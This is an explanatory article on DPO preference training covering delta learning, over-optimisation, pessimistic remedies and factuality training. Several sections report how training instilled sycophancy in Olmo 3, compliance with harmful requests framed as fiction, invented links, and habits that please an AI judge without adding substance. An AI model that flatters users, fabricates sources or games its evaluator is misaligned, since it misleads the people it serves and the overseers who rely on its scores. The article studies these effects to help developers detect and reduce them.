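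They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model near or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, then trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on what remained. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

A second experiment used a feature that a program can count, the number of bold headings in an answer:

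| Training of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

A model trained with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two turned nearly every word into a heading, even though no answer in its training pairs had more than three. SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples, whereas DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired answers, far beyond the number in either.

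In the largest test, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the preference data of Tülu 3, whose developers had used GPT-4o to pick the best answers from a pool that included answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more. Geng and colleagues instead took the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. Tülu's SFT checkpoint averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks, about the same as Qwen 2.5 3B. DPO on the small models' answers raised it to 63.4, and DPO on the original pairs raised it to 63.0. About a third of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where style can sway the judge. The rest is harder to explain by style. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.4%, while the model that had written the chosen answers scored 77.7%.

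Across 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, the method's results improved as the gap in quality grew, up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse. In those runs, both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports average gains of only 0.1 to 0.8 points in several set-ups with other small models.

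Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose accuracy depends on the direction of one vector of weights. Training moves the student's vector towards the better teacher's and away from the worse teacher's, so its net movement is along the difference between the two. Even when both teachers are poor, this difference points partly towards the ideal vector, because the better teacher's vector is closer to it. The difference also includes every other way the teachers differ. In a space with many dimensions, these other differences rarely line up with the student's own errors, so moderate training usually helps.

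The habits of real language models are unlikely to be so random. If strong models tend to share a habit that weak ones lack, the difference between the two responses will point towards that habit in pair after pair.

### Why a student can exceed both teachers

Suppose that one model, $C$, wrote every chosen answer and another, $R$, wrote every rejected one. Given two answers to the same prompt, Bayes' rule gives the chance that $C$ wrote the first and $R$ the second:

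$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $\log (p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

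The label in such a pair records only which model wrote which answer. DPO therefore rewards anything more typical of $C$ than of $R$, whether or not it improves the answer.

Suppose that $C$ opens 30% of its answers with a compliment, $R$ opens 10% that way, and the student 20%. The odds of a compliment are then 3.86 times as high for $C$ as for $R$. If the teachers differ in nothing else and beta is 1, the best policy multiplies the student's odds by the same factor, which raises its rate to 49%, higher than either teacher's. With beta at 0.5, the rate rises to 79%.

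### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 built much of their preference data on delta learning. The set for the 7-billion-parameter chat model, part of a collection called Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs:

- In 125,000 pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one.
- In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and the loser from the answers of 23 open models.
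- The remaining 10,000 continue longer conversations. According to Ettinger and colleagues, either the two Qwen3 models or GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 wrote their final turns.

Other developers have reused the approach. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a new model on the pairs made for Olmo 3's reasoning model, and those pairs also come from the two Qwen3 models. At first, this training made the new model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. The problem went away when the team switched off a mechanism that balances work between parts of the network.

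In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues looked for sycophancy as a side effect of these pairs. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. The sycophancy rate is the share of challenges after which the model switched to a wrong answer.

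It rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO, and stayed at 33.0% after reinforcement learning. To find the cause, the researchers had different teachers answer the same prompts and trained 15 new students from the SFT checkpoint. A selection shows the pattern:

| Teacher for chosen answers (its rate) | Teacher for rejected answers (its rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
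| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

The student became almost three times as sycophantic as the more sycophantic teacher when trained with the original pair. When the labels were reversed, it showed almost no sycophancy. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation among students.

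The two OLMo 2 models help separate sycophancy from size, because the smaller model is the more sycophantic one. The student's changes were small, but they matched the teachers' relative sycophancy rather than their relative size. The ratio does not explain every result, however. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, so it should have made the larger difference as the rejected teacher, but it made a much smaller one. How much the two teachers differ in other ways may also matter.

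Nothing in the pairs appears to teach sycophancy. Only 4% contain more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer endorsed the user's position. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, that answer was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time.

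Removing the pairs thought to be responsible did not reduce sycophancy either. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after DPO, then filtered out the 60,000 pairs whose answers differed in the direction closest to that change. Training on 75,000 randomly selected Qwen3 pairs was enough to raise the sycophancy rate to 31.1%, while 10,000 gave only 14.3%, which suggests that each pair contributes a little. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found hardly any sycophancy in the pairs, and removing 30,000 of them helped only slightly.

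One possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's trait from text that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from labels alone. A neutral student model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge model instructed to love a certain animal chose the preferred list in each pair. DPO on these pairs made the student favour cats or lions, but had little effect for pandas. The judge's choices were taken from its internal probabilities. When the judge answered in words instead, the results were weak and inconsistent.

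The Olmo 3 result is narrower than the word "sycophancy" suggests, because it covers only one kind of test and students with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the user named a wrong answer, the model gave way 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it, so DPO had almost no room to increase that rate.

### Tracing habits to groups of pairs

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, has tried to predict such changes before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a refusal or a table.

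Bhalla and colleagues ran the answers in Dolci through an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded which features became active. They grouped features that tend to occur together, and separately grouped pairs whose answers were about similar topics. Within each group of pairs, they measured how much more often a feature appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and compared this with the rest of the dataset. This removes differences found throughout the dataset, such as the greater length of chosen answers. They kept only effects that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

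These measurements predicted 90% of the variation in how much features changed after DPO. A variant that starts from particular kinds of prompt predicted 58%, partly because the groups it finds are often as small as 0.1% of the data. This variant can still uncover behaviour that a developer would not think to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives several examples:

- In some pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request because the user had presented it as fiction, while the rejected answer refused. After DPO, the model accepted more such requests.
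- Asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave many more links, almost all of them invented.
- It praised users who asked profound-sounding but meaningless questions about physics.
- It eagerly wrote stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers in a small group of pairs had done so, and the rejected ones had declined.

The links in particular make an answer look helpful without adding substance, and a judge that doesn't open them has no reason to mark them down.

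Bhalla and colleagues then tested four ways of keeping a habit out of the model. They filtered the data, steered the model's internal activity during training, added a prompt that asked for the habit so that the model would attribute it to the prompt, or subtracted a score for the habit from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly an answer shows the habit, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Park and colleagues' length penalty has the same form, with the number of tokens as $s(x,y)$.

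On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, subtracting the score was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain on general benchmarks. In earlier work on OLMo 2 7B, Goodfire had traced a similar habit to particular pairs. Filtering out those pairs reduced the habit by 63%, and swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were the wrong way round.

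The repairs were less successful with rarer habits. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four of them: the invented links, the flattery about physics, the strange fiction and a new ability to name the benchmark a question came from. All four declined on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and even that was partial. Filtering out the fiction pairs did not remove the fiction, possibly because the SFT data contained many more examples of it. Training to reduce a single format, such as bold text, often reduced emojis and tables as well.

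Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO barely changed general sycophancy, which seems to contradict the result for Olmo 3. However, their model already scored high on the sycophancy tests before DPO, so its scores had little room to rise. Blank and colleagues found the same when the user named a wrong answer, and saw sycophancy increase only with vaguer challenges. The two studies' results therefore probably differ at least partly because they used different tests.

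Ai2 (2026), the institute behind Olmo, explains in a September post that this work needed more than a finished model. Goodfire could change one part of the training process and compare the result with official checkpoints because Ai2 publishes the individual pairs, intermediate models and training recipes. Few developers release all of these, so outside researchers can rarely trace a habit in a commercial model to its source.

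### The tastes of AI judges

A judge can add habits of its own, even when the student writes all the answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) examined four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that rated answers on several criteria as well as overall. The correlation between style scores and overall scores was 0.999. The judges also penalised some kinds of fault far more than others when the same kind was added to every answer.

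The correlation does not prove that the judges looked only at style. A judge that likes an answer may raise all of that answer's scores, and better models may write better in every respect. The four judges also date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the exact figure is weak evidence about the judges a developer would use today. Still, a model can gain on a judge's overall rating without becoming more accurate or safer. The same researchers built SOS-Bench for this reason, combining 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety that have fixed, objective measures.

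A judge's influence is easy to see in talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). To avoid modern habits, they took its first question-and-answer examples from sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then ran online DPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge's average rating for how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts outside the training set.

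The same judge chose the preferred answers and gave the ratings, so part of the rise may reflect that judge's preferences. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie came out of this stage "speaking in listicles", the numbered articles common on the web. Levine and colleagues attribute such anachronisms to AI feedback, and hope eventually to use models trained on old text as judges.

The most likely cause of talkie's lists is the modern judge used in training, because the lists became dominant during that training. Talkie could also have learned to write lists from its cookbooks, which must have contained many, or from modern text that slipped through the filters. Levine and colleagues report no run with another algorithm or another judge, so we can learn little about DPO in particular from this case. Any method that optimised the same ratings could have had the same result.

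### Which of these effects belong to DPO

Blank and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Starting from the same Olmo 3 checkpoint, they used the same preference data with several training methods:

| Training method | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| Further SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
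| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |

Further SFT produced nearly half of DPO's increase, so any training on these answers would probably have made the model somewhat more sycophantic. The rest of the increase depends on the contrast with rejected answers. All the methods below SFT in the table use this contrast, and none did better than DPO. A seventh method, APO-Down, reached 44.5%, but nearly half of that model's second answers were unusable. The methods ran with different settings, so their ranking means little.

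Reinforcement learning can also pass on habits if a model supplies the reward. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models on made-up syllables or numbers, scored by a judge model with a favourite animal. The students' preferences shifted slightly towards that animal in 17 of 46 experiments. By contrast, Olmo 3's sycophancy hardly changed during reinforcement learning, where the rewards came largely from checks on the answer.

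DPO does not by itself make a model sycophantic. The official DPO stage of Tülu 3, whose pairs came from many models, lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts but took the answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

They therefore recommend choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge select from a large pool of models. The pool reduced the problem in Olmo 3 but didn't remove it, since training on only the GPT-judged pairs still gave a sycophancy rate of 21.1%. Matching the teachers on one habit doesn't remove their differences in others. If a developer matches them by picking two models of nearly equal strength, the quality gap that delta learning relies on may also shrink.

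## When more DPO training makes answers worse

The DPO loss can keep falling after the answers have stopped improving, so a developer needs to know when further training starts to make them worse.

Let $\hat J$ be the measure that training improves and $J$ the quality it should track. A run over-optimises between an earlier checkpoint $s$ and a later checkpoint $t$ if

$$\hat J(\pi_t) > \hat J(\pi_s) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_t) < J(\pi_s)$$

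For DPO, $\hat J$ is the fit to the preference pairs, which improves as the loss falls. $J$ is usually the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed set of other answers. Losses at different values of beta are not comparable, so studies that vary beta plot quality against the KL divergence from the reference model instead of against the loss.

In over-optimisation, the answers a model writes get worse as training continues. This differs from overfitting, in which the model gets better at ranking the answers in its training pairs but worse at ranking those in new pairs from the same source. Either can occur without the other. Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen answer, is also distinct because it can accompany better or worse writing.

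A model can add headings that some readers dislike without being over-optimised. If most readers still prefer its answers, it may still be improving by the developer's measure. The choice of measure matters, because a checkpoint can be past its peak for accuracy while a judge's preference for its answers is still rising.

### How a policy can exploit its own reward

In RLHF, a policy can exploit the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward also applies to answers unlike any in the preference pairs, and users see the answers that this reward makes likely. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that there is no theoretical guarantee that the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls.

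*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. Labellers split evenly between A and B, and no pair contains C. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, the loss is lowest when the policy makes A and B equally likely. The policy can therefore give A, B and C probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, or of 1%, 1% and 98%. The loss is 0.693 in both cases, but the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.32 in the first and 0.99 in the second.

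Each preference pair supplies one constraint, and even a large dataset has far fewer pairs than a single prompt has possible answers. Many policies therefore fit the data equally well, and some favour answers that no labeller has seen. A real network cannot adjust the probability of each answer separately, so the policy it reaches depends on how it generalises.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network to choose paths through a branching tree. They fine-tuned it on three paths and then trained it on one preference pair. DPO and two related losses all tended to move much of the probability to paths outside the data, and repeated DPO runs gave very different results. One pair is extremely little data, so the experiment shows that the problem can arise but not how large it is in language models.

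### The 2024 scaling laws

The same researchers measured over-optimisation in Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR summaries, they trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They tried seven values of beta for each loss, and each run made one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. At four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

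For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under the loosest constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best a quarter of the way through the pass over the training data, then declined while the divergence kept growing. At that point the models had seen no pair twice, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

The smallest model moved much further from its reference at the same settings and declined almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Adding the length correction of Park and colleagues to the middle-sized model changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so training had over-optimised more than length.

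Training statistics were little help in predicting when answers would get worse. Within each model size, neither the loss nor how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs was clearly related to the win rate. The likelihood of chosen answers fell while summaries improved, and kept falling as they got worse.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF in 2023:

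$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ stands for quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a$ is twice $b$, the peak is at $d = e$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The results therefore support a peak more strongly than this particular formula. A developer would need several completed runs to estimate the constants.

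These models are now old and small, but later work has found the same decline in larger ones. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped substantially.

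The timing of the decline varies, however. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a second pass through the TL;DR pairs raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 49.7% to 52.2%. Settings such as beta and the learning rate probably affect when the decline begins, so a fixed limit on the number of passes is unreliable.

### Near-certain preferences and IPO

The KL penalty weakens as the recorded preferences approach certainty. Let $h$ be the chosen answer's log ratio minus the rejected answer's, so that the DPO margin is $\beta h$. If the chosen answer wins a share $p$ of repeated comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest at

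$$h = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%, which is the share that a single label per pair always records.

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives the gap a finite target. Its loss for each pair is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ has a role similar to beta's. Averaged over repeated labels, this loss is lowest at $h = (p - 0.5)/\tau$. The table compares the best gaps with $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1:

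| Share of comparisons won | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

Once the gap passes the target, the IPO gradient reverses and pulls the gap back, whereas the DPO gradient only shrinks. This fits the lower KL divergences IPO reached in the 2024 experiments. But IPO constrains only the difference between two answers, so it does not determine how much probability goes to answers outside the data. With one label per pair, IPO also sets the same target for a clear win and a near tie.

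### Thin coverage

How well a dataset constrains a policy depends on its coverage, meaning how often it contains the answers that the policy would write. Barla and colleagues use a standard measure:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the pairs. If the policy and the data have the same distribution, $C$ is 1. A policy that always gives one particular answer has a $C$ of 2 if that answer makes up half the data, and 100 if it makes up 1%. In their analysis, the bound on lost quality grows with $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, so the second policy needs 50 times as many pairs for the same bound.

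Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest $C$ of any policy, including policies nobody would want, because DPO treats its estimated rewards as equally reliable for all answers. If it overestimates the reward for a rare answer, training can make the policy more likely to give that answer.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) analyses how this happens. Suppose a good answer has a reward 1 point above a bad one, so the bad answer still wins 27% of comparisons. If the dataset compares the two only once, DPO may learn to favour the bad answer, however much evidence there is about other answers. A good answer can also lose its only comparison, and training then damages a model that already preferred it.

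Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both errors can be serious even in problems with three answers and rewards between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the data cover the best answer well, but DPO and IPO still have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 of reward. Collecting more pairs with the same kind of imbalance does not remove the risk, and neither does a small KL divergence from the starting model. These cases are constructed, so they do not show how often such errors occur in practice.

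### Pessimistic remedies

Pessimistic methods trust a high reward less where the data are sparse. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the implicit reward from $\beta \log z$ to

$$\beta(z + \log z), \qquad z = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The margin is the difference between two such rewards, and χPO also limits this margin to a fixed range. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the policy must reach a margin of 1 by raising only the chosen answer's probability. DPO multiplies that probability by about 22,000, and χPO by about 9. The added $z$ has little effect when an answer becomes much less likely, so χPO mainly restrains increases in probability.

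χPO's guarantee depends only on coverage of a good policy, but it assumes that the pairs came from the reference model. UltraFeedback and many other datasets do not meet this condition. Barla and colleagues give an example in which the reference model almost always picks a bad answer, while the data mostly contain the best one. χPO treats the best answer as unreliable because the reference model rarely gives it, even though the data contain ample evidence for it.

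Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), first appeared in February 2026 and does not need to know where the answers came from. It works as follows:

1. Divide the preference pairs into two or more equal subsets that do not overlap.
2. Train a separate small set of added weights, called an adapter, on each subset with a slightly modified DPO loss. The original model's weights stay frozen.
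3. When writing, take the lowest probability that any of the resulting models gives to each possible next token, then rescale these values so that they add up to one.

For example, suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. The lowest values for each token are 50%, 5% and 10%, which become 77%, 8% and 15% after rescaling to sum to 100%. A token therefore ends up with a low probability if only one model gives it a high one. If a chance label in one subset has made a bad answer more likely under one model, the lower probabilities from the other models can suppress it.

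Barla and colleagues tested PEPO on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off instead of declining. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model after its best pass:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The differences are well above the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points, but they come from one random seed, and a judge's preference does not show whether accuracy improved. PEPO may be stable partly because, with three subsets, each adapter receives a third as many updates per pass as ordinary DPO, which could delay a decline.

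The mathematical guarantee also gives no useful figure for a language model, because it treats every prompt and answer as a separate entry in a table and its bound grows with the number of possible answers. PEPO has to run every adapter for each token it generates. Its output comes from a combination of models, so developers have no single checkpoint from which to start another training stage. Adding more subsets does not always improve results, because each adapter then learns from fewer pairs. Two subsets worked best for the 7-billion-parameter models.

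### Choosing when to stop

The usual protection against overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. Barla and colleagues found that this chose a suboptimal DPO checkpoint. In their runs, higher held-out losses came with better win rates, so the model's answers kept improving after that loss had started to rise.

One likely reason is that a few badly misranked pairs can dominate the average loss. A pair with a margin of −5 adds about 5.0 to the total, while raising another pair's margin from 2 to 5 reduces it by only 0.12. A policy can therefore write better answers to most prompts while its average loss gets worse.

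A developer can decide when to stop DPO training by saving checkpoints, sampling answers from each and having them judged. Barla and colleagues identified the best passes this way, yet they conclude that early stopping is not an option because a developer cannot monitor the quality of the answers during training. They are right that a loss computed on fixed pairs does not measure that quality. Judging sampled answers takes more work than reading a loss curve, and it is only as reliable as the test used. A developer who stops at the highest win rate can still miss a loss of accuracy.

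### Less repetition, worse mathematics

DPO can improve the behaviour it targets while damaging a different ability, as a November 2026 experiment shows. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model to read and write single bytes instead of tokens. The converted model often repeated itself, so they sampled its answers and paired clean ones, as the preferred answers, with repetitive ones. Their loss was length-normalised and included an SFT term on the preferred answers.

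Training directly on 4,460 pairs lowered the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%. But accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 bytes. The growth is surprising because the rejected answer was longer in 99% of the pairs.

In another run, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own clean answers. For logic problems, they chose the correct solutions with the shortest reasoning. After DPO, GSM8K accuracy was 92.7%. The SFT term alone had not been enough to protect the model's reasoning. Fine-tuning first seems to have protected much of it, though this run also used more pairs and more DPO steps.

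A further round cut the share of bad samples to 0.2%, mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning before it answered. Of 252 reasoning sections, 211 were shorter than 60 characters. Zhang and colleagues trace this to their rule of choosing the shortest clean answer, which favoured samples with little reasoning. They changed the rule so that the two answers in each pair had similar total lengths and the chosen one had at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one.

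The drop in GSM8K accuracy counts as over-optimisation if the developer cares about both repetition and mathematics. But the study reports no win rates or accuracy for intermediate checkpoints, so it cannot show whether a shorter DPO run would have reduced repetition without lowering accuracy. The loss of reasoning has a clearer cause, because the preference pairs favoured answers with less reasoning.

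### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data

Comparing DPO with reinforcement learning helps to separate the effects of the loss, the fixed pairs and the labels. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on five preference datasets. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and used prompts from the same dataset.

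PPO had a higher average score than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of preference data mattered more. The starting model averaged 56.8. DPO on Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 lowered this to 51.5, largely because the model became less safe, while DPO on UltraFeedback raised it to 61.0. These datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. When UltraFeedback's single overall ratings were used instead of its separate ratings for each quality, the score was 60.3, so changing only the labels made as large a difference as the average gap between PPO and DPO.

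This study is now of historical interest, and PPO differed from DPO in both its loss and its use of fresh answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* isolates the second difference by using the DPO loss throughout. The researchers trained a reward model on the fixed TL;DR pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and made new pairs from the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones:

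| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs, then on fresh pairs | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training on fresh pairs gained about 6 points with the same loss, the same number of updates and no new human labels. This is strong evidence that the fixed pairs limit DPO on this task. The fresh pairs came from a single batch, so a developer can get this benefit without sampling throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes a similar compromise by mixing such a batch with existing pairs.

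The gain needs explaining because the reward model learned only from the original labels. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which is close to the earlier finding that a reward model can need fewer pairs than a policy. To test this, the researchers made the two tasks closer in difficulty. When the summaries were only two words long, fresh pairs raised the win rate only slightly, from 21.9% to 23.2%. Fresh pairs brought no gain when the labels measured word overlap with a hidden reference summary, a score that is as hard to predict as a high-scoring summary is to write.

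Newer comparisons favour fresh data less consistently. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tests Direct Nash Optimization, which trains a model on its own answers in successive rounds. After three rounds, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for offline DPO. Against an older GPT-4 model, however, offline DPO scored higher than the first two rounds of Direct Nash Optimization. GPT-4o both helped to produce the training signal and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences.

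In mathematics, whether online reinforcement learning beats offline methods depends on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained models on GSM8K with several methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning reached 58.0%, ahead of SFT at 54.4% and DPO at 49.8%. At 0.5 billion, it did slightly worse than the best offline methods and cost 46 times as much. The larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from, which suggests that training on a model's own new answers helps only if some of them are good.

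A better loss could still narrow the gap. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that some explanations for DPO's weakness do not apply to offline methods that correct its flaws. PEPO gives this some support, because it avoided the decline without new answers or labels. But neither a better loss nor fresh sampling will correct labels that reward the wrong thing, as the online experiments on formatting showed.

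## Faithfulness and factual accuracy after DPO

Researchers use the word "faithful" in two senses. An answer is faithful to a source if the source supports its claims, and a model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Factual accuracy is a separate property, and means that the answer's claims are true. DPO can improve one of these three properties while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

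Suppose a newspaper article says a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1937. A summary that gives 1932 is faithful to the article but inaccurate. If the model instead writes 1937, a date it learned in training, the summary is accurate but unfaithful. If the model also writes that it took the date from the article, its stated reasoning is unfaithful too, because the date came from training.

In practice, a test of accuracy also needs a source to check claims against. FActScore, a common test, splits a text into individual claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports.

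### Pairs that differ in accuracy

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to reduce false claims with DPO. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, scored them automatically, and paired biographies of the same person whenever their scores differed, which gave up to 45 pairs per person. Checking the biographies by hand would have been expensive, since a professional fact-checker needs about nine minutes for each.

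Claims were scored in two ways. The first was FActScore, which checks claims against a source. In the second, which needed no source, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer became the claim's score. The second method rewards claims about which the model is consistent. These are more often true, but they can still be false.

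The best results were error rates 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than those of Llama 2's official chat model. Among the methods compared, only DPO with FActScore labels both added correct claims and removed false ones. But FActScore was also used to measure the results, so some of the gain may come from learning FActScore's mistakes. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) draws its preference labels from several metrics, which makes training less dependent on the errors of any one.

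The biographies in each pair came from the same model, so their styles were similar. The clearest consistent difference between the chosen and rejected biographies was the share of claims that were correct.

### How accurate examples can increase false claims

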